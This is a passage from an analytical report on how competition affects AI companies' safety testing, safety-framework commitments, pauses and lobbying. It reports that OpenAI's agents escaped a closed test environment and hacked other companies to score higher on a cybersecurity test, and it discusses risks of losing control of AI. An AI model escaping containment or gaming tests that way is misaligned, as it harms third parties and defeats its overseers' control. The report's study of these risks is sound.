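The finding in the title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a full step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round. In a simpler analysis that averages over the players' previous choices, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

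The experiment shows how people behave in a race, but it cannot show how much rivalry adds to risk-taking because every group had a rival. The winner also took almost the entire prize, unlike in the chatbot market. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to weigh their winnings against harm to strangers.

Participants saw after every round whether their opponent had been safe, whereas Google could see in 2022 that OpenAI had released a chatbot, but not how thoroughly OpenAI had tested it. A company in that position may wrongly assume that its rival has dropped precautions, and drop them too. Detailed safety reports would make that mistake less likely.

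### Companies that waited or restricted access

Pressure from a rival does not always lead to an early release. Apple delayed its rebuilt Siri assistant in 2025, even though chatbots from OpenAI and Google had been on the market for years. Apple said the new assistant did not yet work reliably enough. Apple sells phones, and few customers were likely to abandon theirs over an assistant, so waiting was less risky for its business than it would have been for OpenAI's. The delay shows that an incumbent can wait if its main business is secure. It is weaker evidence about safety, since Apple also had a commercial reason not to release an unreliable product.

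Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026. This is closer to the caution expected under safety norms, because the company gave up potential customers. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) reports that Anthropic had pulled ahead of OpenAI over the previous year, with annualised revenue above $65 billion against about $40 billion. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts that a leader with a comfortable margin will be careful, so the restriction is weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

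Unless OpenAI chose it freely, a similar restriction by the company would not show that caution spreads between competitors. If the government requested it, the restriction would be evidence of official influence, and other companies might not do the same without a request.

OpenAI's record in 2025 includes better evidence that safety work can survive competition. In the spring it declared a "code orange", a lesser alarm, over ChatGPT's flattery and put more people and money into the problem. In October it declared another to speed up ChatGPT's growth. That same month it said it had cut by 65 percent the share of GPT-5 answers that fell short of its mental health rules. The company was under competitive pressure at the time, but lawsuits and bad publicity also gave it a strong reason to act. Dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, such as help with biological weapons, do not create this legal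 and public pressure.

By August 2026, OpenAI was responding to Anthropic's lead by closing side projects, including Sora, and promising a "safety-first approach". A firm that has fallen behind can evidently see some advantage in looking careful. That doesn't mean it is more careful, and OpenAI made the promise as senior executives were leaving.

### Shorter testing and worse testing

Testing can take less time without getting worse. Suppose a company plans to have 10 people test a model for 30 days, but after a rival's impressive release it doubles the team and allows only 20 days. The model now gets 400 person-days of testing instead of 300. Automated tests can shorten the schedule further. Google's lawyers may have completed one-day reviews for Bard by setting aside all other work or by reading less carefully, and the speed alone doesn't show which.

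More staff cannot fully make up for lost testing time, however. Outside experts need time to learn how a model behaves, and some harms appear only after long use. The problems with GPT-4o became apparent about a year after its release, when some people had been talking to it for extended periods, so even a very large team could not have found them all in two weeks.

Testing can also get worse even when the schedule doesn't change, for instance if testers use examples the model was trained on or make little effort to draw out its full abilities. Or a company can test well and then disregard the result, which is the main charge against Google in 2023. Its reviewers had time to examine Bard and reach a conclusion, but the company allegedly then changed their document or decided to launch regardless. More testing time would not have prevented this, but a rule that reviewers' advice must reach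 the final decision-makers unaltered might have.

The evidence that hurrying weakened safety work is fairly strong for Google. Insiders and documents describe a faster review route and a greater willingness to take risks within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The evidence is weak for OpenAI, because although the company probably refused some extra time, it published more tests than before and had tolerated known regressions before the emergency began.

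The companies could produce better data without much difficulty. For each model, they could publish when the final version was ready, when each major test began and ended, and how many staff and outside experts were involved. They could list the tests they had planned but did not run, any pass mark they changed during the process, and any reviewer who advised against release. A separate list of serious problems found after the launch would show what the tests had missed.

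The most important evidence of whether a rival's launch reduced testing is the company's original schedule. If a company had planned six weeks of testing before Gemini 3 appeared and carried out only four, the launch might explain the cut, but if it had always planned four, the launch would not have shortened it. A single cut could still be a coincidence, because companies also change their plans when a model turns out better or worse than expected. With records of a few dozen releases, researchers could compare those that came less than a month after a rival's launch with the rest, to see whether those models got less testing and had more problems later.

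## Do safety commitments hold when a rival moves ahead?

Careful testing protects people only if the company acts on the results. Some companies once promised in their safety frameworks to stop work on a dangerous model until they had the right mitigations. Such a promise is easy to keep until a company has a dangerous model and is about to lose its lead to a rival.

### Clauses about competitors

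At least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025 took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly, according to Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London.

| Company | What the company considers | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether a rival has passed, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent mitigations | Anthropic lowers its own mitigations |
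| OpenAI | Whether a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable mitigations | OpenAI lowers its own, under certain conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Whether public models are about as capable and less well secured | Google DeepMind protects its model less strictly against theft |
| Meta | Whether a catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | The model does not count as "critical" |
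| Microsoft | How much the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models | The model counts as less dangerous |
| Amazon | How much the model adds to public research and existing tools | The model counts as less dangerous |

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no clause allowing it to lower its safety requirements in response to another developer. The company added one in April 2025 and set out the conditions in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI said it would rigorously confirm that the risk had changed, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, before lowering its requirements. It would also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer.

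In February 2025, Google DeepMind went further than OpenAI, writing that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". That sentence applied to the protocols in general and had none of OpenAI's conditions. Google DeepMind deleted it in September 2025 but kept the narrower provision on theft. That provision makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is easier to steal.

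Unlike OpenAI's clause, Meta's test depends on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If a competitor's model could help a terrorist just as much, Meta could conclude that its own model is below the threshold. It would then not need to relax any requirements or announce anything. Williams and colleagues note that Meta does not explain how it applies the test in practice.

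These clauses also help companies legally under California's SB 53, because a company that uses one to lower its mitigations is still complying with its framework.

By the summer of 2026 the leading companies had not returned to firmer promises. A reviewer on the Future of Life Institute's panel noted that OpenAI's framework still allowed adjustments that depend on competitors. The panel also found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own. So although Google DeepMind removed an excuse for ignoring its protocols when it deleted the conditional sentence, the protocols themselves promised less than before.

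### Can a company match a careless rival without adding risk?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both defended their clauses by arguing that strict mitigations may achieve little once a rival offers the same dangerous help without them, because anyone who wants that help can use the rival's model. Williams and colleagues break this reasoning into three judgements that a company would have to get right, and doubt that companies can make any of them reliably.

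The company must first establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own. Companies struggle to assess the danger of even the models they built. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a company may have only press releases and model reports, which can exaggerate the model's abilities or rely on tests that are not comparable. If it overestimates how dangerous the rival's model is, it lowers its own mitigations unnecessarily.

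The company must then establish that the rival's mitigations are weaker. Rivals keep some mitigations secret for security or commercial reasons, and an outsider who only chats with a model cannot see them all. Two companies may also get equally good results with different methods. A hurried company also has a financial incentive to conclude that its rival is careless.

Finally, it must show that lowering its own mitigations would not meaningfully raise the total risk. For deliberate misuse, this is true only if bad actors know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. A terrorist might know only the most famous chatbot, or lack the hardware to run an open-weight model. Someone might also be able to do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone, and Williams and colleagues think this is where the argument is most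 likely to fail.

The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and a rival's carelessness does not make a company's own users any safer. The risk of losing control of a model also adds up across companies. Suppose one careless company's model has a 1 percent chance of escaping control in a year, and five careful companies' models have a 0.1 percent chance each. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one escape is about 1.5 percent. If the five careful companies relax their safeguards until each model's chance is 0.9 percent, they are all still safer than the careless one, but the chance of at least one escape rises to about 5.4 percent.

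OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would therefore not be enough in this example. Its other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, would forbid the change only if OpenAI estimated the total risk correctly and did not treat its own small share as negligible.

Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to lower safety standards by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers. They find a partial precedent in biology, where an extra laboratory working on a virus that many others already study adds relatively little risk. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, while AI companies mostly judge for themselves how much risk they add.

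A company that relaxes its mitigations may also weaken its position in court. It would struggle to argue that a harm was unforeseeable if it had once taken precautions against it. It also can't always escape liability by arguing that a rival's model would have caused the harm anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions, for example, hold each employer that exposed a worker to asbestos responsible for the worker's disease, even if the exposure at other employers would have been enough to cause it.

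### How small concessions add up

Even if every firm judged its own increase in risk correctly, the overall level of risk could climb without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose each firm in turn accepts 5 percent more risk than the firm that moved before it. After *n* steps, the accepted risk is 1.05^*n* times the original level.

| Steps | Baseline moves with the last firm | Baseline fixed at the start |
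|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 2.08 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 4.32 | 1.05 |

If each step raises the accepted level of risk by 5 percent, the level doubles in about 15 steps. Six companies that each revised their requirements once a year would get there in two and a half years. Nobody would have approved a doubling, and each firm could truthfully say that it had accepted only slightly more risk than its competitor. The 5 percent figure is arbitrary, but a smaller one would only delay the doubling. At 1 percent, it takes 70 steps.

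The ratchet stops if companies compare their models with a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, rather than with whatever their rivals released last month. OpenAI's condition would also stop it if every company adopted the condition and kept to it, because each firm could then move towards the least careful one but not past it. But at least one competitor may have no such rule, and Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could then quickly lead the others to lower their standards.

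The ratchet is an illustration, and no one has measured such steps in real companies. But outsiders can track the wording of companies' safety commitments, and Anthropic's have the longest record.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted mitigations into levels and promised to match them to what its models could do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level.

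Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments first. In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover any developer that passed a threshold without equivalent mitigations and so posed a serious risk to the world. It no longer promised to consult governments first, but it did promise to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

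Some of the other changes had no stated connection with competitors. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed tests, which is plausible. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it began applying a planned security standard, it dropped the requirement that the standard stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It said the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees. A company can evidently loosen a promise because it has become inconvenient or looks mistaken, even when no rival is involved.

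By early 2026, Anthropic was getting closer to the point where its more demanding safety commitments would apply. On 10 February it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. On 24 February it rewrote its safety policy and removed the unilateral promise to pause.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but slower laboratory trials gave unclear results, and more powerful models had arrived by the time the trials ended. Second, governments had become less interested in safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the mitigations required at the higher levels on its own. Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining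 those levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but preferred to admit the problem.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which a step that would help if everyone took it may be useless or harmful if only one company does. If a careful developer paused while others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

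Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise in case a careless rival moved ahead, so the revision is hard to classify as a defensive response to any particular release. But it does show how far expected competition can weaken a promise before anyone has tested it.

### What Anthropic promises now

In an appendix, Anthropic describes three scenarios in which it makes promises that depend on its competitors. Only two of these can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the rate of AI progress.

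| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it has one or loses its lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
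| A competitor has adopted a clearly better mitigation that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

None of these promises covers the case where a competitor is level or ahead and cannot show that its model is safe, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the table, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so.

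The scenarios closely follow the theory of races. Anthropic now promises to delay for as long as it has a significant lead, which fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader is as careful as its lead allows. It also promises to match competitors if they are all careful, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms hold back as long as their rivals do. This second promise can reward restraint, because a rival that invests in safety gives Anthropic a reason to do the same.

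However, competitors' restraint counts under the policy only if Anthropic has strong evidence of it for every relevant competitor, so one secretive or careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

The new policy does put some obstacles in the way of the ratchet. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve. The company must also publish what it knows about competitors' models and mitigations, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. It promises to disclose when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if their share of the total risk is small.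 Readers could then notice if the total risk was rising, but nothing in the policy would stop the rise.

For the rest, Anthropic relies on reports about its models every three to six months and on a public list of nonbinding goals. Companies sometimes meet such goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build an internal system by January 2027 that would find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal did not require it to hold back a model.

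### Was the old promise worth keeping?

Anthropic had always been able to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity argued that readers had misunderstood the old policy, seeing it as "binding ourselves to the mast", a commitment the company could not undo.

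That is a fair description of the text, given the emergency clause of 2023 and the broader one of 2024. But it supports much of the critics' case. If a company can withdraw its promise to pause whenever the promise would constrain it, then rivals, employees and governments cannot rely on that promise. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the retreat.

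Anthropic argues that a lone pause would make the world less safe, but that depends on who is left in the race. In one version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team knows the others' capabilities and considers losing as bad as a disaster. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the leader's safety level is only 0.1, because the second team is so close. If the second team pauses, the race becomes much safer, because the leader's margin grows to 0.6 and its safety level rises with it.

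But if the third team is at 0.75 instead of 0.3, the leader's safety level rises only from 0.1 to 0.15 when the second team stops. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger when many developers are close together than when two are far ahead of the rest. The model also treats all teams as equally concerned about safety. If the company that stops would have been more careful with a given lead than its rivals would be, its absence does some harm.

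Anthropic's other claim is that a company needs to be at the frontier to influence its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that his strategy of setting an example, the race to the top, still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that Anthropic's best practice is still "woefully inadequate", so spreading it does not justify encouraging others to race towards powerful AI. He accepts that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is against its own interests.

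The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that it said openly that it would not stop alone. It could have kept the word "pause" and quietly defined the thresholds so that no model ever reached them, which would have misled people more. Still, Anthropic could also have kept a narrower unilateral promise, such as stopping for a fixed number of weeks whenever it could not rule out a catastrophic risk. Such a limited pause would not have let rivals take over the industry.

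### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies twice a year. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. They used evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
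| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Anthropic has the best grade for its safety framework, even though the reviewers singled out its retreat for criticism. They credited the company with detailed definitions, a named officer responsible for the policy and outside checks on whether it follows its procedures. They also criticised frameworks that leave the final decision with the people who want to release the model. OpenAI's leadership, for instance, can override its safety advisory group.

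Axios objected that the institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is a good reason to treat the grades cautiously. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, not all of them graded every area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A panel less worried about catastrophe might have given Anthropic a B or an A overall.

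The objection has much less force against the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause, because anyone can check this by comparing versions of the published documents. Anthropic itself says it no longer makes the unilateral commitment.

Stelling and colleagues, who used fixed criteria, had rated the frameworks similarly poorly in 2025, when no company scored more than 35 percent. Neither assessment measured whether companies keep their promises under pressure. The institute's evidence ended just before two companies gave some indication of whether they would.

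### OpenAI's pauses in July and August 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. The agents did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several kinds of work that the company then stopped. Immediately after the incident, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then checked the other work case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models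 it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

A separate discovery added to the delay. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the hack, might have reached its framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it planned to delay the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

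*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that threshold, and that the company had never before done so over safety. OpenAI did roughly what it had promised even though Anthropic had by then overtaken it in revenue. This is the best evidence so far against the view that companies abandon such promises under competition. The measures also required substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring alone takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

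There are reasons not to read too much into this pause. OpenAI had just publicly lost control of its own agents and could not safely have kept using the same test environments. Altman said the breach forced the company to pause, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work throughout. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

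The episode also didn't test OpenAI's clause about competitors. The obvious comparison for Astra was Anthropic's Mythos, which had also shown exceptional hacking abilities. But Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so OpenAI could hardly have claimed that a rival had released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The clause would apply if, for example, a competitor published the weights of a model as capable as Astra.

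### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic has since slowed down, though no public accident or promise required it to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

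The delay weakens the case for assuming that a company that softens its promises will also soften its behaviour, since Anthropic did more for safety nine months after dropping its pledge than it had while the pledge was in force. The delay also hurt the company less than the theory of races would suggest, at least at first. Its shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading is thin evidence, though, and investors may have been reacting to rumours at the time of a code-breaking breakthrough.

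Critics remained concerned about Anthropic as a whole. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months.

Amodei's announcement also gives a rough idea of how much less cautious a company is when it acts alone. He proposed requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait on its own. Some of that gap may reflect the difference between a trial and a finished rule, but a company that fears losing ground would probably choose a shorter wait.

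Anthropic says it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January 2027. If a competitor releases a stronger model before then, the company will have to choose between keeping its schedule and protecting its competitive position, and no unilateral promise would prevent it from abandoning the schedule.

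## Do established firms lobby for stricter or looser rules?

A law could hold Anthropic to its delay even if a competitor released a stronger model. But AI companies try to influence what such laws require. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia have supported or opposed many of the major proposals since 2023. Most of the six have asked for looser rules, or for one federal law instead of many state laws. Anthropic has usually asked for stricter rules, although it helped to soften a California bill.

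### Who supported what

| Proposal | Outcome | Companies' positions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licences for the most capable models (2023) | Never became law | OpenAI and Microsoft proposed them. Google preferred to rely on existing agencies. |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | The governor vetoed it | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. |
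| Ten-year block on state AI laws (2025) | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 | Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly pressed for it through lobbyists. OpenAI wanted federal law to override state law, and Nvidia's chief executive later argued against state-by-state rules. Anthropic opposed the block. |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Became law | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. |
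| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Became law in a weaker form | Anthropic and OpenAI supported the final version. A campaign fund backed by OpenAI's president fought the bill. |
| Delays to the EU's AI Act (2025) | The European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for high-risk uses | A trade group that includes Google and Meta had asked for a pause, as had Mistral. |
| Limits on open-weight models (2026) | No general ban | Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed a letter against them. Anthropic did not sign, but said it had never sought a ban. |

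OpenAI's position changed the most. In May 2023, when ChatGPT had few serious rivals, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later, when OpenAI was competing with Google, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. A licence that few competitors could get would have protected OpenAI in 2023, but by 2025 it could have lost customers while waiting for approval.

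That explanation is a little too simple, because OpenAI resisted one set of strict rules before it called for another. In 2022, it lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the high-risk category of the AI Act, which was still a draft.

Microsoft also changed its position. In May 2023, when its partner OpenAI led the market, Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. By 2026 it was renting out computing power for many companies' models and leading the campaign against restrictions on open weights.

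Anthropic pushed for stricter rules as it grew. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei says the company helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. But its support for the RAISE Act, New York's law, came late. When the legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. When it endorsed SB 53 a few months later, Anthropic asked for more detailed reports on safety tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules.

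By 2026, OpenAI was also asking for some rules. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objected to the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill, warned against "fragmented oversight", and suggested a requirement like the one in Illinois for annual outside audits. An audit requirement is stricter than anything in SB 53, but a company that already needs an audit for Illinois would pay little more to meet a matching rule in Massachusetts.

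### Lobbying in Washington

The nonprofit Issue One found that eight large technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The 2025 company totals below come from Issue One's count, as reported by Raw Story and by Particle.news in *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The 2026 figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times; Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026); and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

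| Company | 2025 | Part of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $5.9 million in the third quarter |
| Google (2025 figure is for its parent, Alphabet) | $16.6 million | About $6.5 million in the first half |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $5 million in the first half |
| Nvidia | Almost $5 million | $7.5 million in the third quarter, together with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million in the first half |
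| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | $2.2 million in the first half |

Meta spent more than eight times as much on lobbying as Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic is catching up. Its spending rose by more than 330 percent in 2025, and it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. POGO, a watchdog group, estimates that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI have together spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

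These totals do not show what a company asked for. They also cover matters such as taxes, government contracts and chip exports, so Meta's $26.3 million cannot all be counted as opposition to safety rules. Issue One found that 30 of the 324 lobbyists the six companies paid in the second quarter of 2026 worked for firms representing at least two of the six.

A large lobbying budget also doesn't guarantee success. According to Minkin of Issue One, eight technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Congress considered the block on state AI laws. She says the industry heavily backed the block, but the Senate removed it almost unanimously.

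### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

Companies and their executives also funded election campaigns, mostly through super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

| Fund | Main known donors | What it wants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light federal rules that override state laws | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025, just over $20 million left after the elections |
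| Meta's four committees | Meta | Candidates friendly to AI | $65 million, of which Meta took back $25 million |
| Public First and its nonprofit, Public First Action | Anthropic ($20 million in February 2026); Amodei ($1 million) | Stronger safeguards | The nonprofit had more than $50 million in April 2026 |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the donors to Leading the Future, and *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) relays The New York Times' reporting on Meta's refunds. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and it had disclosed only Anthropic when *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported on its finances, so outsiders don't know who gave the rest of its money.

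Anthropic said it gave the $20 million because "vast resources" had gone to groups that opposed more regulation, so it was responding to other people's political money rather than to a new model. Molly White, who tracks the spending, said the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (NPR report carried by WYSU, 2026). But Anthropic gave as a company, while the money on OpenAI's side came from its president and investors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that the money not pay for election work. Such a condition has limited effect if the group can pay for elections with other donors' money.

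The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in the Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts the support at $19 million, but that figure covers several groups that favour safety rules. Sledge analysed election filings and found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million.

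Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same AI rules. Leading the Future's $8 million campaign against Bores may still have frightened other legislators, who could conclude that writing an AI bill invites a similar campaign against them.

Before that, both networks had a good record. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries and two had yet to face voters, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Public First Action's candidates had won every race except Bores's. But funds can improve their record by backing likely winners. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency fund Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

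In the general election, the AI funds mostly avoided close races, which Sledge found had received only 5 percent of the funds' direct spending by late October. The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman reportedly cancelled a further gift of $25 million.

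These results are weak evidence of what voters think of safety frameworks. Many voters were angry about data centres and jobs, and they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. A candidate who lost because of electricity prices might have won if model testing had been the only AI issue.

Company spending was more successful in California. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that California Leads, a committee funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million on moderate Democrats running for the state legislature. Almost all the candidates favoured by the new technology committees won. In one district, outside groups spent $9.2 million helping Mark Pulido and attacking Ada Briceño, a union leader who had been ahead in her own campaign's polls. Briceño blamed the money for her defeat. California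 wrote the first of the new state laws on frontier AI, so a company that wants to influence such rules may get more for its money there than in Congress.

### Anthropic's proposal for mandatory tests

In June 2026 Anthropic asked the federal government for much stricter rules than those in force. Its proposed framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but the financial conditions would leave out most start-ups.

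Covered developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make any of these worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to hire an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and access to the most capable models, then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random.

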